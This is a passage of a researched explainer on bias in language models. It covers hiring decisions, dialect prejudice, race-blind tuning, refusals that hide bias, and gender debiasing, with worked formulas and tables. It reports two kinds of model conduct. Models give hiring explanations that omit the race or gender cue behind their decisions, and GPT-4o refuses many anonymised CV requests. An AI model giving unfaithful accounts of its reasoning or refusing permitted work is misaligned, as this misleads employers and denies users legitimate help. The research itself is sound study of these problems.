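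The prompt didn't mention the volunteer's race, so a rule like OpenAI's from 2022 should have varied it. Either Google no longer used such a rule or it didn't work here. The pattern probably comes from decades of aid photography. In a 2023 experiment, Midjourney produced pictures of Africa without "any sense of modernity", and Michigan Public (2023) traced them to the many existing photographs of suffering people of color and white Western aid workers.

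### Hiring instructions that worked only in simple tests

Bias in hiring can be harder to see than a diversity instruction that goes wrong in an image generator, because it may be visible only across hundreds of decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models 111 real CVs from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the names and pronouns, so the same CV appeared to come from a Black or white man or woman.

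Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring. With a simple prompt, the gaps were small. In the four open models, the race gap averaged at most two percentage points across the four instructions.

The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the average race gap rose to nearly 12 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 7 to 9 points. Where clear biases appeared, they favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The biases persisted when the researchers removed the passages about diversity from Meta's description, so those passages weren't the main cause.

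Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the bias in one test, but the bias returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, and its explanations never mentioned race or gender. For example, it accepted "Tamika Williams", saying her military computing skills were transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly on the grounds that his experience was military.

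### How the internal edit finds race and gender

Karvonen and Marks also tried an internal edit on the four open models. To find the race direction, they used an earlier study's invented decision scenarios, in which the person was sometimes Black and sometimes white. At each layer, they took the difference between the two groups' average activations, as in the village example. They divided each number in that difference by its usual spread, so that the most variable numbers didn't dominate, and scaled the result to length one. They found the gender direction in the same way.

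The edit then moves every text to the midpoint between the two groups. If h is the activations, u the direction and b the midpoint along it, the edited activations are

h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

Suppose texts about white candidates average 6 along the race direction and texts about Black candidates average 2. The midpoint is 4, so CVs that score 5.5 and 1.8 both move to 4. Later layers can no longer use this direction to distinguish the two CVs. The model makes this change for race and gender at every layer and for every piece of text.

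Ordinary ablation would set both CVs to 0, which is below either group's average and may be a value that rarely occurs in the model. In early trials, Google's Gemma-3 models could not give valid answers after ablation, but they still could when texts were moved to the midpoint.

The edit reduced the average gaps across the four instructions to less than 2.5 points in every model. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college, which is good evidence that the direction represents more than a list of names. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, and the drop was small for most models.

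### The same 1,000 CVs under different names

The table shows how many of 1,000 candidates with identical CVs would get an interview if all of them had names from a given group. The numbers are based on Mistral's interview rates, averaged over the four instructions.

| Prompt and fix | White names | Black names | Men's names | Women's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, instruction | 859 | 879 | 871 | 867 |
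| Meta details, instruction | 339 | 455 | 363 | 431 |
| Meta details, instruction and internal edit | 332 | 327 | 318 | 341 |

Every condition in the study included an instruction, so the table can't show how much the instruction helped by itself. With the Meta details, 116 more candidates got an interview under Black names than under white ones. After the edit, 5 more got one under white names, a difference that could easily be chance. A gap of about 23 between women and men remained.

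The edit produced equal treatment by cutting the number of interviews for Black names by 128, while leaving the number for white names almost unchanged. In Gemma-3 12B, by contrast, it raised the overall interview rate from 53.5% to 67%. An employer would therefore need to check how selective the edited model is, as well as whether it treats the groups alike.

The averages also hide some failures. Under the instruction to check for hidden assumptions, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favored women by 5.4 points.

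### Why an instruction is fragile

An instruction adds text to the prompt, and its effect depends on the rest of that text. The model's activations still encode the candidate's race, which can affect the decision. If the model's reasoning never mentions race, there may also be no step at which the instruction could correct that effect.

The effect of a particular wording is hard to predict. An instruction that warned strongly against discrimination in either direction left Mistral with a race gap of 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 for the other three instructions. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same instruction left a gap of 11 points, while the one about hidden assumptions left 5.

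Some of the bias may also have been present in the simple tests without showing in the results, which would have made the instructions look more effective than they were. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test and 40% with the Meta details. A slight preference changes few decisions when a model accepts almost everyone, but it changes more when many candidates are close to the cutoff. Gemma-2 27B fits this explanation, because it still accepted about 80% of candidates with the added details and its race gap was only about 2 points.

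In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 CVs in a standard Japanese format, with and without an instruction to ignore name and gender. CVs with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the instruction made no meaningful difference overall. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the bias. However, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder.

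Removing names from CVs doesn't always work, because other details can reveal the same information. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymous CVs designed for Singapore, in which languages hinted at ethnicity and hobbies at gender. CVs with details associated with Chinese or white men did better than those with details associated with Malay or Indian women. Karvonen and Marks's study found the opposite gender bias.

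### Where an internal edit could fail

An employer can't apply the edit to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini without access to their weights. Even in an open model, one direction may not capture all the information the edit is meant to remove. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that models spread information about race and ethnicity over many internal units, with separate patterns for group labels, places and languages. A bias that depends on a pattern the chosen direction misses will survive the edit.

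Later tests of gender edits show that a model can give the desired output while the original information remains easy to recover. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) used three existing methods to switch the gender in the activations of Llama-2-7B, then trained new probes to recover the original gender. The probes were right 78% of the time before the edits and 89–99% of the time afterwards. The edits moved men's and women's texts in opposite directions, which may itself have left a recognisable mark. The midpoint edit works differently, so these figures don't show how much information it leaves behind.

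An edit may also cover too few kinds of bias. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction in models' activations that represents a person's perceived expertise. Adding it in a small Gemma model raised the share of candidates the model would hire from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 25%. Income, race and gender all affected this measure of expertise, so an edit that removes only race and gender could leave a bias against poorer candidates.

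Fixing one bias can worsen another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) compared four methods, including prompts and internal edits, on ten models and often found this. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, had more success with narrower edits. In Gemma-2 9B, they reduced stereotypes about race, gender and professions without making the model worse at recognising which group a name suggests. But removing features in the same way for education increased bias. An edit therefore needs testing on the task where an employer will use it, and on biases it wasn't meant to change.

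### Newer models and other hiring decisions

Follow-up studies confirm that hiring bias persists in many models, but its size and direction vary. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on Karvonen and Marks's CVs, using a program that proposes biases and tests for them. The paper reports effects of about 3 to 5 points in favor of women and Black candidates, which the models' reasoning mostly left out. In other cases the reasoning cited race or gender, so models' explanations can sometimes reveal a bias.

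*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or white candidate. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favored white names by 2.1 points. Every later model either favored Black names, by up to 3 points, or showed no clear difference. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear bias by race or gender. These results are encouraging, but the prompts gave only basic facts about each job. Karvonen and Marks found that models could pass such a test and still show bias once the prompt described the company.

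The result also depends on which decision the model makes. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended paying them less than men with the same CV. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pay gap in all five models tested. Male versions of 2,484 CVs got salary estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher on average. Part of the gap came from stereotyped descriptions that the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the descriptions were identical, three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter still gave the male version a higher estimate. An employer who checked only the interview decisions could conclude that a model favored women and miss its lower pay recommendations for them.

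## Racial bias: models that pass direct questions and fail indirect ones

Some models do well on tests for overt racial bias and badly on tests for covert racial bias. Expressed bias is overt when it appears in response to a question that names a group, such as "Black people", and covert when the text only hints at the group, for example through dialect. Developers know to test for bias based on the name on a CV, which is a fairly obvious clue to race. The way a person writes can also be a clue, but fewer tests cover it.

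### One sentence in two dialects

Linguists have long studied prejudice with the matched-guise test, in which listeners hear the same message in two accents or dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the test for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and a translation of each into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The "be" follows the dialect's grammar and marks something that happens regularly. Without mentioning race, the researchers put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model made next words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

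The score for a word x is the average log ratio of its two probabilities:

q(x) = average of log[P(x after African American English) / P(x after Standard American English)]

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 4% after the dialect version of one sentence and 2% after the standard version. The log ratio is log(4/2) = 0.69. For a second pair of sentences, it gives 3% both times, so the log ratio is 0. The average is 0.35, so "lazy" is typically about 1.4 times as likely after the dialect version. A positive average means the model associates the word more with African American English than with Standard American English, and a negative average means the reverse.

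### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used adjectives from a series of studies of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. To measure overt bias, they replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "white". The table shows the five adjectives that three OpenAI models linked most strongly with Black people and with the dialect. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not GPT-3, on human feedback.

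| Model | Overt: "Black" in the prompt | Covert: African American English in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

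The covert stereotypes most closely matched those people reported in 1933, when the top five were "lazy", "ignorant", "musical", "religious" and "stupid". The models mostly left out the favorable ones.

When the researchers replaced the adjectives with occupations, the models linked the dialect least with jobs that need a degree, such as professor or economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. Jobs more strongly linked to the dialect had less prestige on average, but the strength of the link explained only about a fifth of the variation in prestige, and the pattern was weak in GPT-3.5.

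The researchers also gave the models hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was an unrelated tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in Standard American English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. GPT-4 chose death less often, but its gap in convictions was larger, at 49.8% against 35.3%. These figures show that dialect can affect a model's decision when it has no relevant evidence. They don't predict real verdicts, because no court would decide a case on one irrelevant tweet.

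### What human feedback changed

The claim that human feedback widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes rests on comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gives the average favorability of each model's top five adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2. It rose from −0.22 to 1.05 for overt stereotypes and from −1.15 to −1.03 for covert ones, and the second change could easily be chance. The gap therefore widened because overt stereotypes became more favorable while covert ones showed no clear change. Outsiders also can't be sure that human feedback was the only important difference between the two models.

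Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the prejudice came from web text, which includes parodies of the dialect. Developers' filters and raters remove much of the open racism because people recognise it. But common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. If so, models inherited dialect prejudice from their training text, and alignment training did not remove it.

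People who rate models' answers may even reinforce racial bias. Marin-Llobet and colleagues point out that these raters have implicit biases of their own. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often scored texts in African American English lower than matching texts in mainstream English. The models also predicted human preferences 4% less accurately for the dialect and favored replies in mainstream English, even to users who wrote in the dialect.

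### Could it just be the grammar?

The models may have been reacting to any text that departs from standard grammar. Hofmann and colleagues tested this by measuring stereotype strength, the average score of the adjectives from the 1933 stereotype minus the average score of the other adjectives. A value of 0 means the text doesn't evoke the stereotype.

They first translated the same stories into three dialects. African American English scored 0.029, Appalachian English 0.015 and Indian English 0.006, which was not clearly different from 0. They then altered about a quarter of the words in the standard versions of the tweets by randomly adding, deleting or swapping letters and words. The scrambled tweets scored 0.048, compared with 0.097 for the originals in African American English, although the scrambled text was much harder for the models to predict. An invented error, "he am going", didn't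 evoke the stereotype. Replacing "she's usually drinking" with "she be drinking", which is correct in African American English, gave a score of 0.111.

These results are good evidence that the models respond to this dialect in particular. But scrambled text still produced half the effect, so part of it may come from a general bias against non-standard writing. The researchers note that some of the random changes, such as a missing "is", also occur in African American English, which would make the scrambled text look more like the dialect.

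The matched tweets also differ in more than grammar. One translation replaces a form of a racial slur with "guy", which could affect how rude the writer seems. The tests of single features, such as "she be drinking", avoid this problem, but the researchers ran them only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which are all far weaker than GPT-4.

### Newer models

In tests published in 2026, the effect persists in most newer models, though its size varies. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models label texts in the two dialects. Eighteen rated speakers of African American English as more toxic and 16 rated them as less intelligent, though the difference in intelligence was statistically significant in only 11. All 19 rated the dialect's speakers as less educated and its texts as less professional in tone. The task may partly justify the lower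 ratings for tone, but it doesn't justify the lower ones for intelligence.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in 2025, was the most extreme case. It gave speakers of the dialect a 22% probability of having been in prison, compared with 0% for speakers of Standard American English. For drug use, the probabilities were 26.9% and 0.4%.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann's team. They had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They measured bias as the average difference between the two versions' ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If a model rates the standard version 0.3 points higher on average and the standard deviation is 0.6, the effect is 0.5, which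 counts as medium.

When the models rated each tweet separately, most effects were small or medium, and nearly all favored the standard version. The effects grew when the models saw both versions together, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. A developer who tests one text at a time could therefore underestimate the bias in uses such as hiring, where a model may have to rank two applicants against each other.

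The researchers then tried to fix Llama's outputs by fine-tuning it to give each dialect tweet the scores it had given the standard version. When Llama rated tweets separately, the gap narrowed for about half of the traits. When it compared the two versions, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. An instruction to be fair sometimes worked better, but its effect varied from run to run.

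Cues other than dialect can also trigger covert bias, and its strength depends on how much information the text provides. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tested questions that hint at a person's group through typical characteristics. When the text didn't contain the answer, all eight open models tested showed more bias with these hints than when the question named the group. When the text did contain the answer, bias was close to zero. Covert bias may therefore do the most damage in close decisions with little evidence. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning can reduce this bias in some cases.

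All these studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show whether those models still judge people by dialect.

### Preference training on Llama

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test of human feedback. They trained their own models from the base version of Llama 3 8B, using Anthropic's public collection of preferences for helpful and harmless answers, and compared three methods. Two of them, DPO and ORPO, adjust the model directly to favor the answers that raters preferred. The third, RLOO, uses a reward model.

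None of the methods changed the covert bias much, while the overt bias shifted more easily. The covert bias also remained when the researchers trained for three rounds instead of one, used either of two other preference datasets, or started from a different base model, Mistral 7B. When they first fine-tuned Llama on example answers, as developers usually do, its associations became even harder to change.

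They also translated the preference data into African American English, in case the models had simply seen too little of it. After training on the translations, the models linked more of the words with the dialect, but the overall pattern remained. The experiments were small compared with a company's training, and the preference data weren't designed to address dialect. The results show that general training for harmlessness doesn't fix covert bias as a side effect. Data that target the bias might do better.

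Some results differ from those of Hofmann's team. The Llama base model linked both very favorable and very unfavorable adjectives with the dialect and neutral ones with Standard American English. It therefore treated the dialect's speakers differently, but not always unfavorably. The Llama models, which are small, also failed the direct questions, as their overt stereotypes about Black people were unfavorable on average, unlike those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

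### When a model reads "black" as a color

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) suspected that a tuned model might pass direct questions and fail indirect ones because it suppresses bias only when it detects that a question concerns race.

One study compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B. Direct prompts asked whether the model agreed that "black" was related to, for example, a revolver. Indirect prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", without saying whether "black" and "white" meant races or colors. Tuning reduced the share of biased answers to direct prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On indirect prompts, it raised the share of answers that linked "black" with weapons, guilt or negative words from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random pairing would give 50%.

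When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names that suggest race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the tuned model's figure fell to 38.5%. When they stated that the words were colors, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as without any explanation. The tuned model seemed to treat the ambiguous words as colors.

To check this inside a model, they used the smaller Llama 3 8B. They saved its activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing prompts. They then asked the model whether a hidden word referred to race or color, and replaced its activations for that word with the saved ones. The score is

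race-blind score = change in P(color) − change in P(race)

If the replacement makes "color" 12 percentage points more likely and "race" 7 points less likely, the score is 0.12 + 0.07 = 0.19. The tuned model scored 0.19 on the ambiguous prompts, the same as when the prompt said the words were colors. It scored −0.35 for names, so it could still represent race when the clue was clear. The base model scored close to 0, leaning slightly toward race.

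The researchers propose making the model more aware of race. They took activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while Llama 3 8B processed the ambiguous prompts. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as races reduced the rate to about 42%, close to random pairing. The edits worked best in the model's early layers, where they also cut biased answers to direct questions from 61.1% to 11.5%. After fine-tuning all the layers, or only the late ones, the model gave no clear answer about 17% of the time, compared with less than 4% for the early layers.

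The experiments support the idea that recognising race changes a tuned model's answers. But they don't directly show a safeguard switching on or establish that tuning made the model more prejudiced against Black people. English has long linked the color black with evil and white with innocence, and even simple models that only track which words occur together can learn such associations. A model that reads "black" as a color rather than a race may pair it with "guilty" for this reason. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, regardless of what the model represents internally. This standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but it makes the rise to 91.4% weak evidence about how the model judges people.

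### Does naming the group help?

If recognising race triggers safeguards, telling a model which dialect it is reading should reduce its bias. Kondapally and colleagues tried this and got mixed results. Naming the dialects reduced bias in Llama and DeepSeek-V3 when the models rated tweets separately. When the models compared the two dialect versions of a tweet side by side, naming the dialects increased bias in DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model.

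Kondapally's team sees a conflict with Hofmann's results, in which overt stereotypes were much more favorable than covert ones, but the two teams measured overt bias differently. Hofmann's team asked about Black people without showing any dialect, whereas Kondapally's team left the dialect in the prompt and named it. A model may describe Black people favorably in general and still rate a particular tweet harshly.

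The race-awareness remedy adds information about race, while Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in their hiring study by removing it. These results seem to conflict, but both may be right, because the models judging CVs were already using this information and the model in the pairing test was ignoring it. Neither team tried the other's remedy or tested its own on dialect, where it isn't clear which would work.

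### Biases behind a refusal

A model can also appear fair because it refuses to answer. Suppose it refuses 90 of 100 questions about race and gives a stereotyped answer to 9 of the other 10. A test that counts refusals as fair would score it 91% fair, even though 90% of the answers it gave were stereotyped.

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to separate refusals from bias by giving seven recent models about 45,000 prompts. The prompts covered nine kinds of bias, including race, caste and accent, and seven tasks, from choosing a leader to filling in a blank. Their stereotype score was the share of answered prompts that got a stereotyped answer, with 50% meaning no preference. Race had one of the lowest scores, at 60.6%, compared with 72.7% for caste and 83.8% for politics.

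They conclude that models resist stereotypes on direct tasks and reproduce them on indirect ones, but some of their figures contradict this. When the models had to choose between two groups for a role or resource, they refused 16.1% of the time and gave a stereotyped answer in 98% of the other cases. On the less direct task of completing sentences, the stereotype score was lower, at 81.5%. The direct choices still show more stereotyping if refusals are counted as fair. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the direct choices and always gave a stereotyped answer otherwise, so about 77% of all its responses were stereotyped. For sentence completion the figure was about 56%.

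One direct task does fit the study's conclusion. When the models judged which of two statements was more plausible, the average score was 53.7%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6%, which means it usually chose against the stereotype. The study therefore shows that a model's bias depends heavily on the task, but not that direct questions always elicit less bias.

On fill-in-the-blank prompts about race, the models refused 13.6% of those with negative descriptions and 3.4% of those with positive ones. They were also more willing to call Brahmins, an upper caste in India, "pure" than to call Chamars, a caste long treated as untouchable, "polluted". Positive descriptions can still express stereotypes. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to write in the dialect produced stereotyped content in a very positive tone,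 which a filter for hostile language would miss.

In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) steered models' activations so that they refused less often, then checked which groups their answers favored. The preferences that appeared after steering differed markedly from the models' normal responses. Steering may change more than the tendency to refuse, so those preferences may not exactly match what the models would otherwise have answered. A refusal prevents harm in the conversation where it occurs. But an employer who needs a ranking of applicants will probably reword the request until the model provides one, and a hidden preference could then affect who gets the job.

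## Gender stereotypes: less visible after fine-tuning, still encoded inside

Before chatbots became common, researchers were already asking whether a fix removes a bias or only hides it. They first studied the question for gender in word embeddings, which give every word a fixed list of numbers. A program sets these numbers based on which words appear near each other, so words with similar meanings get similar lists.

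### Taking gender out of word embeddings

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding learned from Google News that represents each word as 300 numbers. The direction from "man" to "woman" (the difference between their numbers) was close to the direction from "king" to "queen", but also to the direction from "computer programmer" to "homemaker".

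The researchers combined ten pairs, such as "he" and "she", into a single gender direction. They removed the component along this direction from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and made these words equally close to both members of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Crowd workers then judged 150 analogies the embedding produced for "she" and "he". The share that at least half of the workers considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, and the embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning.

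Bolukbasi and colleagues already knew that gender could also affect the similarity between neutral words. For example, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed about two thirds of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. Their fix helped in this example, but they had no reliable way to measure such indirect bias overall.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that much of the gender bias remained after the embedding was edited. They took the 500 most "female" and 500 most "male" words in the original embedding, leaving out words such as "mother" that have a gender by definition. A program then sorted the edited vectors for these words into two clusters by similarity, without gender labels. In a second test, a classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original gender association of 4,000 others. They also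 ran both tests on embeddings from a 2018 method that collects gender information in one number during training, so that users can discard it.

| Method | Clusters that match gender: before | After | Classifier accuracy: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a direction (2016) | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Discarding one number (2018) | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

A made-up embedding with two numbers per word shows how this can happen. The first number represents gender and the second represents closeness to words about care. "Nurse" is (4, 3), "receptionist" is (3, 2), "captain" is (−4, −3) and "warrior" is (−3, −2). Setting the first number to zero leaves "nurse" and "receptionist" with 3 and 2, and "captain" and "warrior" with −3 and −2, so the two groups are still easy to tell apart. In the real embedding, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it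 was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A program that screens CVs could therefore still learn to prefer words that are more common in men's CVs.

Some of the clustering has little to do with stereotypes. The most "female" words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which any good embedding would place near each other. But the pattern also held for professions, which are less likely to cluster because of a shared topic.

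### Fixes that make a bias easier to extract

A fix can even make the information it targets easier to find inside a model. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, showed this for shortcuts in language tests, not for gender. In one test, a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first. Models often answer yes when the second sentence reuses words from the first, so they may infer "The lawyer thanked the judge" from "The judge thanked the lawyer". The fixes trained a weaker model that learned the shortcut, then trained the main model to rely on it less.

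The researchers used a probe to measure how easily they could extract the shortcut from the activations:

compression = bits needed to record the labels without the activations / bits needed with them

Recording 1,000 yes-or-no labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If the probe's predictions reduce this to 250, the compression is 4. One of the most effective fixes raised accuracy on sentences designed to catch the word-overlap shortcut from 38.9% to 75.3%, but it also raised compression from 3.2 to 4.8, which means the shortcut became easier to extract. A model may have to recognise a shortcut to avoid it, so easier extraction doesn't necessarily mean the fix failed. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) found that several other methods made shortcuts easier to extract, but it describes a new one that made them harder to extract.

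For gender, the results depended on which fix was used. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained models to predict people's professions from their biographies. The models predicted a profession more accurately for women if it had many women, and for men if it had many men. The correlation between the gap in accuracy for women and men and the share of women in a profession was 0.76.

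Dropping examples until each profession had equal numbers of men and women reduced the correlation to 0.32, though gender remained about as easy to extract as before. When the researchers retrained only the model's last layer, the correlation rose to 0.70. Balancing the data had mostly changed how the last layer used gender information, which the earlier layers still supplied. Deleting names and words such as "she" from the biographies made gender much harder to extract but reduced the correlation only to 0.70.

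### The same prompts for outputs and activations

These were all fairly small models trained for narrow tasks. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) studied three open chat models that had already been through alignment training: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They fine-tuned the models further on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias. The models' general abilities stayed about the same.

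The prompts were neutral openings such as "My friend is a nurse" or "Someone I know loves boxing". They covered 14 professions and 16 sports, as well as subjects with no obvious link to gender, such as diseases and months of birth. Each model wrote ten completions for each of six openings, or 60 per profession. A larger Llama model labelled each completion as female, male or neutral, based only on explicit clues such as "she" or "father". The score for a profession is

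score = (female − male) / (female + male + neutral)

A score of 1 means that every completion was female, and −1 that every one was male. For Llama, "electrician" went from −0.90 before fine-tuning to −0.17 after it. To take an illustration, 3 female and 57 male completions would produce the first score:

(3 − 57) / 60 = −0.90

And 5 female, 15 male and 40 neutral completions would produce the second:

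(5 − 15) / 60 ≈ −0.17

In this example, most of the improvement comes from neutral completions, and three quarters of the electricians with a stated gender are still men. A model that wrote 10 male completions, 50 neutral ones and no female ones would also score −0.17. Bouchouchi and colleagues reasonably count neutral answers as unbiased, but this can make a remaining skew look small. The animal stories that Finkley and colleagues collected would score only −0.38 by the same formula, although 95% of the animals given a sex were male.

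To measure bias inside the models, the researchers found a gender direction from pairs such as "woman" and "man", then calculated how far the activations for each neutral prompt lay along it. They used the same prompts as for the outputs, so they could compare the two measures profession by profession.

### What fine-tuning left in place

Before fine-tuning, Llama almost always portrayed nurses and secretaries as women, and electricians and butchers as men. The researchers measured such differences with a polarization score, based on how far the scores for individual professions lie from their average. Fine-tuning reduced the polarization score in all three models, but least in Mistral.

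Inside Llama, the change was smaller. Professions moved somewhat closer together along the gender direction, but they were still further apart than along almost all of 200 random directions. Their order also stayed similar, and the professions the fine-tuned model placed nearest the female end were still largely those the original model had described as women's.

The researchers then told the fine-tuned models to describe each person as people would have in the 1950s, reflecting the gender roles of the time. The stereotypes returned at about their original strength or higher. The researchers removed the gender direction at every layer to test whether it was responsible. The table shows Llama's polarization scores for professions.

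| Condition | Normal model | Gender direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| After fine-tuning, with the 1950s instruction | 0.39 | 0.11 |

This is good evidence that the direction affects what Llama writes, but weaker evidence about stereotypes in particular. Removing the direction might make it harder for the model to write "he" or "she" about anyone, which would also lower the score. Testing whether the edited model still refers to "my sister" as "she" would help check this.

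### Nurses in bedtime stories

Fine-tuning reduced polarization on some realistic tasks but not on others. When Llama wrote short reading exercises for people learning English, polarization fell from 0.28 to 0.08. In bedtime stories about the same professions, it didn't fall. In the published examples, the nurse had a woman's name both before fine-tuning (Luna) and after it (Emma).

The difference may arise because gender is easier to avoid in a reading exercise than in a bedtime story. An exercise can explain what "a librarian" does and use "they" throughout, but a story usually has a hero with a name and a pronoun. A model that has mainly learned to write neutrally still has to choose the hero's gender, and it may choose by stereotype. Removing the gender direction did reduce the bias in stories.

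Adding more women to stories doesn't necessarily remove gender stereotypes. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write stories about people in 106 occupations. Women were the main characters in at least 80% of stories for 35 occupations, and men for only five. But the order of the occupations, from most female to most male, still followed people's stereotypes, and more closely than it followed US workforce figures. For Gemma 2 27B, about 86% of occupation pairs were in the same order as in a survey of stereotypes, compared with 81% for the workforce figures.

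Developers' attempts to represent women better probably explain some of the increase. If so, these attempts may not carry over to characters developers hadn't thought about. Finkley and colleagues chose talking animals partly because they expected nobody had tuned models for such characters. Just over half of the few female animals in the stories were cats.

Newer models still show gender bias, and one test can miss bias that another finds. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, gave ten models sentences in the style of young children, such as one about a favorite doll, and asked them to imagine the writer. Two models attributed "boyish" sentences to girls more often than they attributed "girlish" ones to boys. Three did the opposite, and five, including GPT-5.5, showed no clear difference. But GPT-5.5 showed no difference mainly because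 it followed the stereotype about nine times in ten for both kinds of sentence.

The two researchers also asked GPT-5.5 to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether it would be acceptable to abuse someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Its ratings averaged 1.04 when the victim was a woman and 6.10 when the victim was a man. A developer who had used only the first test, and looked only for a difference between boys and girls, would have expected no such gap.

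### Do internal measures predict outputs?

If internal associations reliably predicted biased outputs, developers could check a model's activations instead of testing it on every task, but early results were discouraging. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made word embeddings more or less biased and used them in hundreds of models that either worked out whom a pronoun referred to or detected hate speech. In most conditions, bias in the embeddings had no correlation, or a negative one, with bias in the models' results.

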